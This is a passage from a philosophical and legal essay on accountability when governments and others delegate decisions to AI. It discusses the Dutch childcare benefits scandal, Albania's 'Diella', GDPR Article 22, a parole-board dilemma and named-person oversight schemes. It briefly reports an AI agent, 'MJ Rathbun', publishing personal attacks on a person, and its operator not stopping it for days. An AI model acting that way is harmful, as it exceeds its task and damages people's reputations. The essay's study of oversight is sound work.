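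Harel and Gadi Perl have extended the argument to AI. According to the summary in *Introduction to the Special Issue* (Duus-Otterstrom and Herlin-Karnell, 2024), they argue that the algorithm, not the public, is the agent responsible for its decisions. They accept that AI may decide better than judges or officials, but they think it cannot explain its decisions. In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Dorfman and Harel say a decision is public only if it is transparent and citizens can both take part in it and challenge it. They think AI often fails these three conditions, for structural reasons that better engineering will not remove.

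Most philosophers think current AI systems cannot be responsible for anything, which conflicts with the claim that the algorithm is responsible. Harel and Perl's argument does not depend on that claim. They need only show that the decision isn't the public's. Whether it is the public's seems to depend on how the office uses the software. Suppose a parliament debates a formula for child benefit and passes it into law. A program that applies the formula to each family only carries out what parliament decided. But if the program has learned from past cases which families look suspicious, nobody proposed or voted for the rule it uses, and perhaps nobody can even state it. The charge that AI distances the public from decisions therefore applies mainly to learned rules rather than to automation as such.

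Language models make the demand for transparency harder to assess, because they can write a fluent letter of reasons for every refusal. In *Reason Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) examines what reasons are worth now that chatbots can simulate reasoning. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced the refusal, so a claimant who answered every point in the letter might be refused again for different stated reasons.

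In *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) calls accuracy, transparency and accountability "easy" problems because people can at least imagine solutions to them. The "hard" problem is whether law made by AI could be legitimate even if the AI reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. By this test, two of Dorfman and Harel's three conditions look easy, since a system could become more transparent and easier to challenge. They therefore have to rely mainly on the third condition, participation, to show that the failure is structural.

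*The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) treats public administrations as communities of practice whose members criticise and learn from each other. For instance, a caseworker who keeps seeing a rule produce absurd results can complain to her colleagues, and the complaint may eventually reach a minister. An AI agent could flag absurd results too, but if it has replaced most of the caseworkers, few people will be left who know the work well enough to argue about those results.

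### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts and agencies must be able to defend the reasoning behind their decisions, whatever theory of representation one accepts. Using AI does not excuse them from this duty, though it can make the duty harder to fulfil. Cofone's example is the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. For most of the 2010s, the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent claims. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants then reviewed the flagged claims without knowing why they had been flagged. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

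A high score led only to a check, but the check could ruin a family because of how officials applied the law. Parents received the benefit in advance and had to pay part of the daycare bill themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their whole share, the authority could demand back the entire year's benefit, even if the missing amount was small. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The authority also refused payment plans to many parents whom it had labelled deliberate or grossly negligent offenders. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

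Some of the worst treatment began with officials rather than the algorithm. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of around 300 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, because officials suspected the agency. In March 2017 one of the authority's own lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but the authority did not follow the advice. The national ombudsman criticised its conduct that August, but parents went on fighting for years, and some who asked for their files received blacked-out pages.

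Politicians eventually answered for the scandal. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, resigned in December 2019. A year later, a parliamentary committee faulted the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The whole government resigned in January 2021. Lodewijk Asscher, who had been minister for social affairs from 2012 to 2017, stepped down as leader of the Labour Party. The Council of State's judges later apologised, and the government promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent, though many waited years for a full settlement.

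The consequences were less severe than this list suggests. The government resigned two months before a scheduled election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won, and he led the next government too. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The Dutch data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in December 2021, partly for its discriminatory use of nationality data, but the authority paid the fine from public funds.

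Ordinary bureaucracy caused most of the damage, so this is not mainly a case of AI breaking the chain of accountability. Humans wrote the all-or-nothing rule, enforced it, ignored the lawyer and upheld the demands for repayment in court. The rule would have bankrupted parents who made small mistakes even if the authority had never used the algorithm. Under a fairer rule, the algorithm would still have led to extra checks on families with dual nationality, which is discrimination, but most of them would have kept their homes.

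The algorithm did create one gap in public accountability, of the kind Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. When a mother asked why the authority had picked her, the civil servant handling her claim did not know. The authority could have reduced this gap, for instance by listing the features that raised each score. If the list had included nationality, some civil servants might have objected much earlier.

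The scandal also shows that having a human make the final decision can add little accountability. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the belief that a reviewer at the end of the process keeps it accountable. By then, other people have chosen the system's goals, its data and which trade-offs are acceptable. The Dutch reviewers could reject an accusation, but they could not see that nationality was one reason they had been given the file.

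### A chain of people

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI need not have such effects if offices design for accountability. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy as a hierarchy in which each official follows set procedures and answers to a superior. In a democracy, elected politicians are at the top. Officials accept limits on their discretion in return for secure jobs and little personal blame as long as they keep to the rules.

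The chain of accountability works because officials mind losing their jobs, their rank or their liberty. Schmitz and Bryson think software cannot take a place in that chain, because an engineer can switch off or rewrite whatever makes it respond to penalties. Their argument does not depend on whether software is conscious. They conclude that every moral agent in the chain must be human and answerable to elected officials. They compare AI to the procedures and filing systems that already shape what officials do without being responsible for it. If people mistakenly treat an AI system as responsible, they create what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, a responsibility gap that nobody notices because the system seems to fill it.

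They propose that an office should keep clear and just human lines of accountability, make sure that people working with an AI system can verify that it works correctly, and use AI only where it does not weaken the bureaucracy's legitimacy or long-term stability.

The Dutch tax authority met at least the formal part of the first rule, since its chain of command was made up of people, from the civil servant to the minister. That did not help the parents for years, because information about what was going wrong either did not reach those higher up or reached them and had no effect. The rule seems necessary but far from sufficient.

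The second rule is harder to apply than Schmitz and Bryson's example suggests. They imagine a system that highlights points of dispute between two documents, which an official can check by reading them. An official cannot check a fraud score by reading the claim, because a dishonest claim may look like an honest one. The office could investigate a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims to see how often the scores were right. That would test the system as a whole, but it would not give a particular family a reason for the decision on its claim.

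The third rule rests on a less familiar worry, that an office may lose its variety of moral outlooks if it replaces many officials with one system. Schmitz and Bryson follow the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who thinks public services work well partly because of this variety. Strict and lenient caseworkers correct each other, and some officials question bad instructions or expose them. The Dutch lawyer's warning failed, but an office staffed mainly by software might not have had anyone to write it. Schmitz and Bryson also fear that a government relying on a few AI companies could become vulnerable to blackmail or to a supplier losing interest.

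Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, discusses a similar fear that the legal philosopher John Gardner had about privatisation. Gardner thought Dorfman and Harel's question was too narrow, because handing over one service after another would gradually shift political power to large corporations, even if companies ran each service well. His objection applies readily to AI, whether or not software can act in the public's name.

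### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister in his new cabinet. Diella had begun that January as an assistant on the government's public services website, where people apply for official documents. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, developed it with Microsoft. Rama said that Diella would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?* gives the general argument for this hope, that an AI system has no friends to favour.

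The title gave the software no ministerial power of its own. Under Albania's constitution, a minister must be eligible for election to parliament, and so must be an adult citizen. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", but did not appoint Diella as a minister. Rama therefore has to answer to parliament for what Diella does, and firms that lose a tender can still appeal to the country's procurement review body. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. When parliament met to vote on the cabinet, members heard a video speech by Diella's avatar, but could not question it as they would a minister.

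In December 2025 a court placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest after anti-corruption prosecutors accused them of rigging tenders. The accusations did not concern Diella's decisions, but they show the weakness in Rama's promise, because the people who configure such a system and choose its criteria may still favour their friends. Early in 2026 the actress who had lent Diella her face and voice went to court to stop the government from using them. Her complaint was against the people and bodies behind the avatar, which had no means of answering it itself.

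In legal terms, the arrangement meets Schmitz and Bryson's first rule because the decree names a human who answers to parliament. But calling the software a minister encourages people to think that Diella, not Rama, awarded a contract, which is how an ethics sink forms.

### A right to a human decision

The law could give citizens some protection, without any general theory of what only officials can do, by letting them insist that a person decide their cases. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers several possible grounds for such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). These are accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual treatment, and the harmful side effects of machine decisions. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated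 machine decision.

The philosopher John Tasioulas, who is more sympathetic to human judges, argues in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023) that people who compare judges with AI pay too much attention to whether the result follows the law and too little to the process. He says a defendant also has an interest in explanations, in having someone who answers for the decision, and in reciprocity, which is roughly the relation between people who live under the same law and can hold each other to it. Tasioulas does not think these interests rule out AI judges in every setting, but he thinks a court should consider any loss to them even when the AI's results are better.

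The disagreement between Huq and Tasioulas depends partly on whether a machine could ever serve the interests in question. Under Huq's alternative, a court could have ordered the Dutch authority to test its model and remove nationality from it. That would have helped many of the parents, but it would not have given them anyone to argue with.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, is the nearest thing to such a right in law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, a person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest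 the decision. Public bodies will usually rely on the third, so a benefit claimant's protection depends heavily on national legislation.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an office might avoid it by having someone click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A fraud score might likewise count as a decision if officials nearly always follow it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, replaces the country's version of Article 22 with rules that allow most solely automated decisions, provided that people can challenge them and ask for a human to step in.

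Involving a human in an algorithmic decision may reassure people more than it protects them. Boehmer (2024) reports that people generally see decisions by algorithms as less legitimate, and that adding a human may make the decisions seem more legitimate even if it makes them worse. In *Beyond the Human in the Loop*, Perl considers such oversight inadequate for protecting fundamental rights and proposes adapting the rules of due process instead. A right to human review does little for a claimant if the official can only approve or reject a score.

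### Better decisions and less freedom

Some claimants would be better off if a program decided their claims instead of an official. Two caseworkers may treat the same claim differently, and one of them may be prejudiced against the claimant because of their surname. An office can test a program for bias by rerunning it on 10,000 past claims with only the nationality changed and counting how many results differ, which it cannot do with a caseworker. Automated decisions can also be faster and cheaper, so an office could spend the savings on proper appeals. On this view, people who care about citizens should want decisions that are accurate, consistent and easy to review, and should not mind much who or what makes them.

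Consistency is only a benefit if the rule is good. A prejudiced model can harm many more families than a prejudiced caseworker can, because it can be used all over the country. Someone also has to review the decisions. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that making algorithms transparent, or telling people what they would have had to change to get a different result, creates new forms of dependence even though both are meant to empower them. A claimant who can inspect a model but not understand it still needs an expert to tell her whether the decision was fair. These are reasons to design automated decisions carefully rather than reject them.

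Zsolt Kapelner raises an objection that would remain even if the design were excellent. In "Why not Rule by Algorithms?", published in *Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky (2019), he imagines that a cluster of algorithms takes over all political decisions. The algorithms produce much better results than human rulers, work independently of their makers, and do not form a person with desires of its own.

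Kapelner first rejects a popular argument against this arrangement. The philosopher David Estlund opposes rule by experts because reasonable people could suspect the experts of hidden bias. Kapelner replies that people could also reasonably suspect a democracy of producing poor results. Estlund's suspicion counts against experts because they would be ruling over their equals. Algorithms are not people, so nobody would be placing themselves above anyone else.

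Kapelner thinks citizens would lose their freedom. He imagines that a scientist has put a chip in his brain that switches off his deliberation whenever he faces a choice about his career and picks an option at random. The scientist never interferes again and does not know what Kapelner ends up doing. Kapelner is unfree because his own will no longer counts, even though no one else's will has replaced it. He thinks citizens under the algorithms would be in the same position with regard to their laws. People would have set up the arrangement that kept citizens from influencing those laws and could change it, unlike the facts that keep them from breathing in outer space.

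One might object that a single voter in a large democracy has almost no influence either. Kapelner can answer that voters together decide who governs, and that their arguments and protests sometimes change the result. The comparison with the chip is still stretched, because a person's career is theirs to choose in a way that their country's tax rate is not. And if citizens can change the arrangement, as he says, their will still has some weight. His argument is strongest if ending rule by the algorithms would be so difficult that hardly anyone could seriously propose it.

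Kapelner thinks even partial automation can threaten freedom by weakening democratic control. The size of the threat depends on who can still change the system. If a parliament sets the rules for a benefit, can see how the software applies them and can switch it off after an election, citizens may have more control than they had over thousands of caseworkers. Citizens have less control if the benefits office cannot replace its software supplier or its staff no longer know how to do the work by hand, even if every payment is correct.

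## What responsibility gaps do to the case against delegation

Perhaps the most familiar reason for keeping AI out of important decisions is that nobody can hold a machine responsible when it gets a decision wrong. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation stating that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so "must never make a management decision".

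One argument against delegation moves directly from missing accountability to a prohibition. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call people who reason in a similar way from responsibility gaps to a ban on autonomous machines "fatalists". Someone who argues this way may also want to hold the retention claim, that whoever delegates a decision stays responsible for it, but the two positions are hard to combine.

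### A killing after parole

In an invented case, a state parole board that decides 2,000 cases a year and releases about half of the prisoners hands the work to an AI agent. The agent reads each file, questions the prisoner and orders or refuses release. It makes the same kinds of mistakes as the board did, and equally often. The board tested it thoroughly, and nobody was careless. In its second year, the agent releases a man who has served twelve years for armed robbery. Four months later he kills a shop assistant, and her brother asks who is responsible.

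The killer is responsible for the killing, but the brother is asking about the release. He may be right that the board would have kept this man in prison, because two equally accurate decision-makers can make different mistakes. Even if the board and the agent each release 20 people a year who go on to commit serious violence, they may not release the same 20.

The closest real case to the invented agent is in Louisiana. ProPublica reported in April 2025 that a new law there gave much of the parole board's power to an algorithm called TIGER. Its scores are based on facts prisoners cannot change and leave out what they have done to rehabilitate themselves. Unlike the invented agent, TIGER can bar prisoners from parole but cannot release anyone. ProPublica found that no other US state uses such scores to bar people automatically. After this and other changes, hearings fell from 1,785 in the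 two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office to 714 in his first two years.

*The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) describes a case with the same structure as the invented one. A government has to choose whether human officials or an AI system will decide who receives financial aid, and the two are about equally accurate.

### The dilemma

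The parole case creates a dilemma for anyone who holds both positions:

1. Either the board is as responsible for the release as it would have been if its members had made the decision, or it is less responsible.
2. If it is as responsible, no responsibility has gone missing. Missing responsibility is then no reason to forbid delegation.
3. If it is less responsible, the retention claim is false. People who insist on it anyway are blaming the board's members for something they could neither control nor foresee.
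4. So nobody can consistently forbid the delegation because responsibility goes missing and also maintain that the board keeps all of it.

This argument is a reconstruction, but several of its parts have been published. Mainz and colleagues make the point behind the second step, that there would be no room for gaps if whoever chose a decision procedure were always fully responsible for its results. The complaint about unfairness in the third step comes from Matthias and Sparrow. Tigard's argument, which Danaher summarises, has a similar either-or structure, but Tigard uses it to deny that gaps exist, not to test a prohibition.

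A critic of delegation could weaken both positions and say that the board keeps some responsibility, while the part that goes missing counts against delegating. This is consistent, but the missing part may be very small. Suppose the board's own members had released the man after a careful hearing. Most people would think they had made a reasonable judgement that turned out terribly, and would not blame them. In that case, delegating the decision did not remove any blame. The members could, however, have explained why they thought he was safe.

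### Answering without being to blame

One way out of the dilemma is to say that the two positions concern different kinds of responsibility. The board remains answerable for the release, but nobody is to blame for it. Kiener's account of answerability without fault supports this. He thinks a person is either answerable or not, although someone who contributed more to the harm may have a stronger duty to answer. On this view, the board and the agent's developers would all owe the brother an answer, and he could reasonably start with the board.

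This makes the retention claim much easier to defend, since it no longer involves blaming anyone for bad luck, but it also weakens the prohibition. If answerability survives, the critic has to object to the loss of blame instead. But a board would have been to blame only if it had been careless, for instance if its members had skipped a psychiatrist's report. An agent that reads every report removes that carelessness along with the person to blame for it, and it would be odd to prefer careless decisions because somebody is to blame for them.

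The critic can object instead that delegation makes the answers worse. The board can tell the brother how it tested the agent and why it trusted the results, but perhaps not why the agent released this man. A human board could have said that the man had stopped drinking and that his sister had offered him a home. This is a real loss, and it also affects prisoners whom the agent refuses. Its size depends on how well people can reconstruct an agent's reasons. The case for a ban would weaken if agents came to keep records that reliably showed why they had decided as they did, so a critic who wants a permanent ban needs a different argument.

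### A ban that rests on respect

The dilemma does not affect Susienka's argument from respect. Even if the board were fully responsible for the agent's decisions, it could still wrong prisoners by not bearing the weight of those decisions itself.

But a ban that rests on respect has little to do with the killing. The man who went free is unlikely to complain that nobody agonised over his release, and the shop assistant had no part in the hearing. The person with the clearest complaint is a harmless prisoner whose case will never make the news. The agent refuses to release him, and he spends another three years in prison although no human has considered what that will mean for him.

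The respect argument may therefore support a rule narrower than a ban: an agent may release prisoners, but only a person may refuse to release them. Susienka might want to go further, since the people the man robbed are owed respect too and might want a person to consider his release. Louisiana has done nearly the opposite, with an algorithm that can only rule prisoners out and people who decide whether to release the rest.

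Susienka also allows exceptions, so her argument cannot settle what the board should do if the agent would save lives.

### Responsibility for the decision to delegate

A third response is to accept that the board could not control or foresee the release, but still hold it responsible because it chose to delegate. Porter (2021) defends this position in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* for cases where nobody was negligent in failing to foresee the harm.

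Porter compares a person who delegates to a machine with a drunk driver, because both choose to give up control. Giving up control is also a normal part of delegating to people. A boss who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting, for example, no longer controls which room the assistant picks.

Porter concludes that when people delegate a task to a system, the results are as attributable to them as if they had acted personally. This is because the system takes the place of a person who would otherwise have done the task, and the people who delegate authorise it to act in their name. Porter does not think that merely setting something in motion makes a person responsible for whatever follows. For example, someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder.

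For Porter, the people who delegate include the user who hands over the task, the regulators who approve the system for that use, and the developers who set its limits and decide that it is ready. In the parole case, they would be the board, whichever authority approved the agent, and the company that built it.

Attributability only means that others can fairly ask these people to justify their part in the decision and judge them by their answer. Whether they are also to blame is a separate question, and here Porter is strict. They escape blame for an unforeseen harm only if:

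- they were not negligent;
- they considered whether the risk was fair, for example whether the people exposed to it would also benefit and had any power to resist it; and
- they delegated for a purpose good enough to justify the risk.

Porter imagines Jacinta, who is fond of her self-driving car and lets it drive her to the supermarket. Tree shadows confuse the car's sensors, and it hits a small child. Jacinta is not obviously negligent, but she may still be to blame, because convenience and a liking for new technology are poor reasons to expose other people to such a risk.

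Porter's account covers harms that a machine causes directly, so applying it to a killing by a released prisoner requires extending it. The account fits a wrongful refusal better, because the agent itself keeps the prisoner locked up. If the extension works, the board's motive matters a great deal. Its members may not be to blame if they wanted to clear a backlog that was keeping hundreds of harmless people in prison, but they probably are if they only wanted to cut the payroll, even though the agent, the release and the killing are the same in both cases.

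Porter thus keeps nearly all of the retention claim and denies that it is unfair, because the board authorised the agent to act for it. The weak point is the idea that authorising an agent is like acting personally. The board's members can justify only their choice of the agent, and that justification would be just as good or bad if the man had never hurt anyone. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. Porter follows Zimmerman, who thinks that people whose choices turn out badly are no more blameworthy than luckier people who chose the same, but are to blame for more things. This view is coherent, but it makes the killing matter less than the brother might expect. The board still cannot answer his question about why this man was free, because it can only explain why it bought the software.

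The account is also demanding. Most people would not blame Jacinta if she had driven herself to the supermarket just as carefully and hit the child. Porter replies that delegating to a machine creates new risks, because it may behave in surprising ways that nobody can stop, and that a less demanding standard would make it easier for people to use machines to avoid responsibility.

Porter's account offers little support for the prohibition claim. If the people who delegate are responsible for everything the system does, no responsibility is missing. Porter also thinks a total ban would go too far, because some systems save lives or spare people harmful work. But Porter considers it plainly blameworthy to delegate a task knowing that it calls for a kind of procedural justice that only a fellow human can provide. If parole hearings call for that kind of justice, the board should not delegate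 them. The critic would need another argument, such as Susienka's, to show that they do.

### Subordinates and companies

If losing control over individual decisions were a good enough reason not to delegate, the board would also have to stop leaving cases to human hearing officers, because it does not control their judgement and cannot foresee all their mistakes. Governments would have to stop hiring companies, whose decisions they control even less. Most people accept both kinds of delegation, so the argument against delegating to AI seems to rule out too much.

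This objection is a reconstruction, but it builds on a comparison that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make. Philosophers who study organisations have described responsibility gaps much like those that worry writers on AI, but they have generally not concluded that people should do without companies. Some, such as Pettit and David Copp, would blame the company itself.

A critic can reply that a hearing officer can be responsible for her own decisions. When the board delegates to her, it gains another person who can answer for a release and be to blame for it. Delegating to software adds no such person. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The critic now objects that the software taking over the decision cannot be responsible for it, rather than that the board loses control.

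The reply is weaker when applied to companies. If Pettit is right that a company can be to blame, the state could let a firm run parole hearings and there would still be someone to blame. If he is wrong, a firm whose employees each make one trivial mistake may leave as large a responsibility gap as an AI agent does. The critic could then oppose handing parole to companies too. Dorfman and Harel might agree, for their own reasons, but that would be awkward for someone who objects only to AI.

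### The cost of refusing to delegate

Now suppose the agent makes better decisions than the board. Each would release 1,000 prisoners a year, but 20 of those released by the board would go on to kill or seriously injure someone, compared with 12 of those released by the agent. If each attacks one person, keeping the decision with the board means eight more victims a year. Anyone who would forbid the delegation because it creates a responsibility gap has to explain why avoiding the gap justifies those eight additional victims.

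Sparrow might say, as he does about war, that having a responsible person is a condition of acting justly, not a benefit to weigh against others. But he was discussing people whom an army itself kills, and the parole board does not kill anyone. The eight victims are bystanders, and it is unclear why they should be harmed so that a responsible person can stay in charge.

The critic can better reply that societies already accept safeguards that lead to deaths. Criminal courts acquit some dangerous defendants because the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and some of those defendants go on to hurt people. Few people want to abandon that standard, even though a lower one might prevent some of these attacks. So a ban on AI parole decisions could be right even if more people died as a result. But the standard of proof protects innocent people from prison, and the critic has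 to identify something comparably important that a human parole board protects. Merely having someone to blame doesn't seem important enough, although respect for the prisoner might be.

It may also be hard to know whether the agent is better. The state finds out what happens to the people it releases, but not what the people it refuses would have done. An agent that kept many more harmless people in prison could look just as safe as one that did not. To compare the two properly, the state would have to release some prisoners whom the agent would have refused, which would be risky. In practice, doubts about the agent's performance may be a stronger reason for caution than the responsibility gap.

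Having the agent advise the board would not avoid the problem either, since a board that often overruled good advice would lose some of the benefit.

### When a gap would be a relief

Danaher welcomes responsibility gaps only for tragic choices. Mainz and colleagues argue more broadly that there is some reason to welcome a gap wherever people are likely to do wrong, because being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for people. This is partly because it exposes them to guilt, blame and punishment. But they also think it makes a person's life go worse in itself, a view they take from the philosopher Victor Tadros.

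In one thought experiment, your daughter Anna has been in a fight with Dora, and both have the same injuries. One of them attacked and the other defended herself. Neither remembers what happened and the camera footage is useless, so nobody will ever know who started it. You still have reason to hope, for Anna's sake, that she wasn't the attacker. Similarly, if officials and a machine would wrongly refuse aid equally often, choosing the machine at least saves some officials from being wrongdoers.

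Mainz and colleagues present this as one reason among others, and accept that people should perhaps avoid most real gaps. The reason is weak in the parole case. If the board's members would have released the man after a careful hearing, they would have done nothing wrong, so delegating saves them only from undeserved blame.

Undeserved blame can still do harm. A parole board whose members fear headlines about released killers may refuse to release many prisoners who would hurt nobody, since newspapers rarely report on such prisoners. An AI agent with no career to protect might treat them more fairly. But this is a reason to defend board members who made careful decisions, and a government can do that without delegating anything.

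A gap would also suit people who want to hide their own responsibility behind a machine. Schiavi calls doing this responsibility laundering, and Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it "agency laundering". For example, a politician who wanted fewer releases could order a very strict agent and then blame its scores when families complained. This is laundering only if the politician has some responsibility to hide. Agency laundering is a good reason to insist on the retention claim for people who choose and configure such systems, but it does not show that nobody may use them.

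### What is left of the three claims

The dilemma does not affect the impossibility claim, because that claim does not depend on who is responsible. But for parole, as for prison sentences, the claim makes little practical difference unless someone adds a prohibition.

The table gives the most serious objection to each claim and what is left of the claim in the parole case. The choice of objections and the last column are a reconstruction.

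| Claim | Most serious objection | Source of the objection | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retention:** the board stays responsible for the agent's decisions | It blames people for what they could not control or foresee | Matthias and Sparrow, on learning machines and weapons | The board must answer for delegating, and is to blame if it was careless or, on Porter's view, lacked a good enough purpose |
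| **Prohibition:** the board must not delegate parole decisions | A ban costs lives if the agent decides better | Porter, against a total ban; the parole figures are invented | A case for human decisions based on respect, strongest for refusals, which large enough benefits could outweigh |
| **Impossibility:** if the agent decides, nobody grants or refuses parole | The prisoner goes free or stays locked up all the same | Reconstruction | Some acts, such as apologising, do require a particular person, but a ban on AI parole decisions needs a separate argument |

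## Making a named person answer for an AI agent

If a parole board has to answer for handing its decisions to an AI agent, someone has to do the answering. Many people who advise on AI agents recommend naming a responsible person for each agent in advance. Whether this fills a responsibility gap depends on what responsibility someone can take on just by agreeing to be named, and on how much control the role gives them.

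### Volunteering for the blame

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed something like this for autonomous weapons in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). They agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for what happens in war, but think he overlooked a candidate. A person of high enough standing could sign what they call a "blank check", accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever the weapon does, even if only the agreement connects that person to its actions. In exchange, the signer gets the prestige of the office. Champagne has since added that the pressure to accept responsibility has to come before a machine's release, because afterwards its makers can fairly say they had no causal link to its decisions.

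Sparrow worried about officers whom the army simply declared responsible. An officer who freely signed to accept responsibility has much less to complain about, but that doesn't make the officer blameworthy. A mother who confesses to her son's burglary may go to prison willingly, but she is still not a burglar. Blameworthiness depends on what a person did, knew and controlled, and signing doesn't change any of these.

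A signature can change how other people may treat the person who signed. A boxer who steps into the ring allows his opponent to hit him, though he has done nothing to deserve it. Similarly, the officer who signs may be treated as blameworthy without being blameworthy. That is enough to give the officer a strong motive to ask how the weapon behaves before signing, and to let the victims' relatives know whom to confront. But punishing a volunteer is not enough if a killing seems to call for someone who really deserves blame.

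Kiener's 2022 article *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* rejects the blank cheque and defends a more modest version. Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system causes, and that they can do so after the harm as well as before it. He compares this to consent. A patient who says "go ahead" makes an operation permissible just by saying so, and a hospital director who tells a family "I will answer for this" gives them a claim to an explanation that they may not have had before. This avoids the problem of the mother's confession, because the director isn't pretending to have done anything wrong. (Kiener's later view, that contributors to a harm are answerable whether or not they volunteer, leaves volunteering with the smaller job of settling which of them speaks.)

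The people victims most want to hear from may not volunteer. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, never gave a name. In a 2012 essay, the philosopher David Enoch argues that people can have a duty to take responsibility for something they are not yet responsible for, when it is close enough to their own agency. The parents who apologise for their five-year-old's bite are in roughly this position. If operators have such a duty, one who refuses is to blame for refusing, which is fully within their control. This is only a partial remedy, because refusing to explain a smear may be much less serious than the smear, and a good deal of blame could still be missing.

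### A name on the public record

In Undark, Schiavi proposes "authorized agency", which does not depend on people volunteering to take responsibility for an agent. It has four parts, and the first is an "authority envelope", which limits what an agent may do, to whom, and with what data. Permission to "use email" would be too vague, so the envelope should specify which kinds of message the agent may send, to whom and for what purposes, and when it has to stop or ask its owner.

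The next requirement is a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorised the envelope and remains answerable for the agent, even if it becomes capable of acting outside the envelope. Schiavi insists that this be a human with real authority, not "the system" or "the team". This person also has an absolute right to pause or disable the agent without bargaining with it or being penalised by an employer. Finally, anything the agent does in public must be traceable to the person who authorised it, so that an outsider can find out who set the limits, who could have prevented the action and who has to answer for it.

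Rathbun's operator would have failed nearly every part of this. Limiting the agent to fixing bugs would have ruled out personal attacks, and Shambaugh would have had a named person to write to. But a right to stop an agent does little good if the person who has it isn't watching. The operator could already stop the agent but did not do so until days after the attack.

Schiavi wants the named person to carry the moral residue he knows from medicine. The comparison is a little generous to the scheme, because a doctor has made the painful decision herself, whereas the human-of-record may learn of the agent's decision from a stranger's complaint. It is reasonable to ask such a person for an explanation and an apology, but the scheme gives no reason to think they deserve blame for everything the agent did.

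The scheme also needs a register of names. Estonia is planning one for AI agents, and a public register of this kind could spare victims much of the work of finding out who is responsible for an agent. Its usefulness would depend on whether registration was compulsory and whether each entry could be traced to a person. Anyone can run an agent like Rathbun on a home computer, and an operator who wants to stay anonymous has no reason to register unless websites or model providers turn unregistered agents away.

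Even with a name at the end of the chain, an inquiry needs to know what each person along it contributed. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose that systems should keep two kinds of evidence. One is about cause. They define the causal contribution of a party *p* to a harm *ω* as

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where *τ* is the agent's course of action and *τ₋ₚ* is the same course with *p*'s decisions removed or neutralised. To take an invented case, if an agent with a combative personality file has a 30% chance of publishing a smear, and the same agent with a neutral file has a 5% chance, then whoever wrote the combative file contributed 0.25. The other kind of evidence is about what each party could have foreseen, judged by what a reasonably informed person in that role should have expected. This stops people from gaining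 anything by not looking. A party's share of responsibility is then proportional to its causal contribution, provided that the harm was foreseeable to it.

The formula gives odd results when there is more than one sufficient cause. If two people each gave the agent an instruction that would have led to the smear by itself, taking away either one changes nothing, so both people score zero. Hu and colleagues also require the shares to add up to one, with any remainder going to "institutional" bodies such as those that set standards or certify systems. But they say an institution bears the remainder only if it could have closed the gap and failed to. If the institutions also did their job, nobody bears the remainder, so there is still a responsibility gap even though the shares are supposed to add up to one.

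### Tracking and tracing

A person can have their name on a form and know nothing about the agent. The idea of meaningful human control, which came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, is an attempt to say what else they need. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions in 2018, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply them to AI agents:

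- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or running the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to be morally responsible for it.

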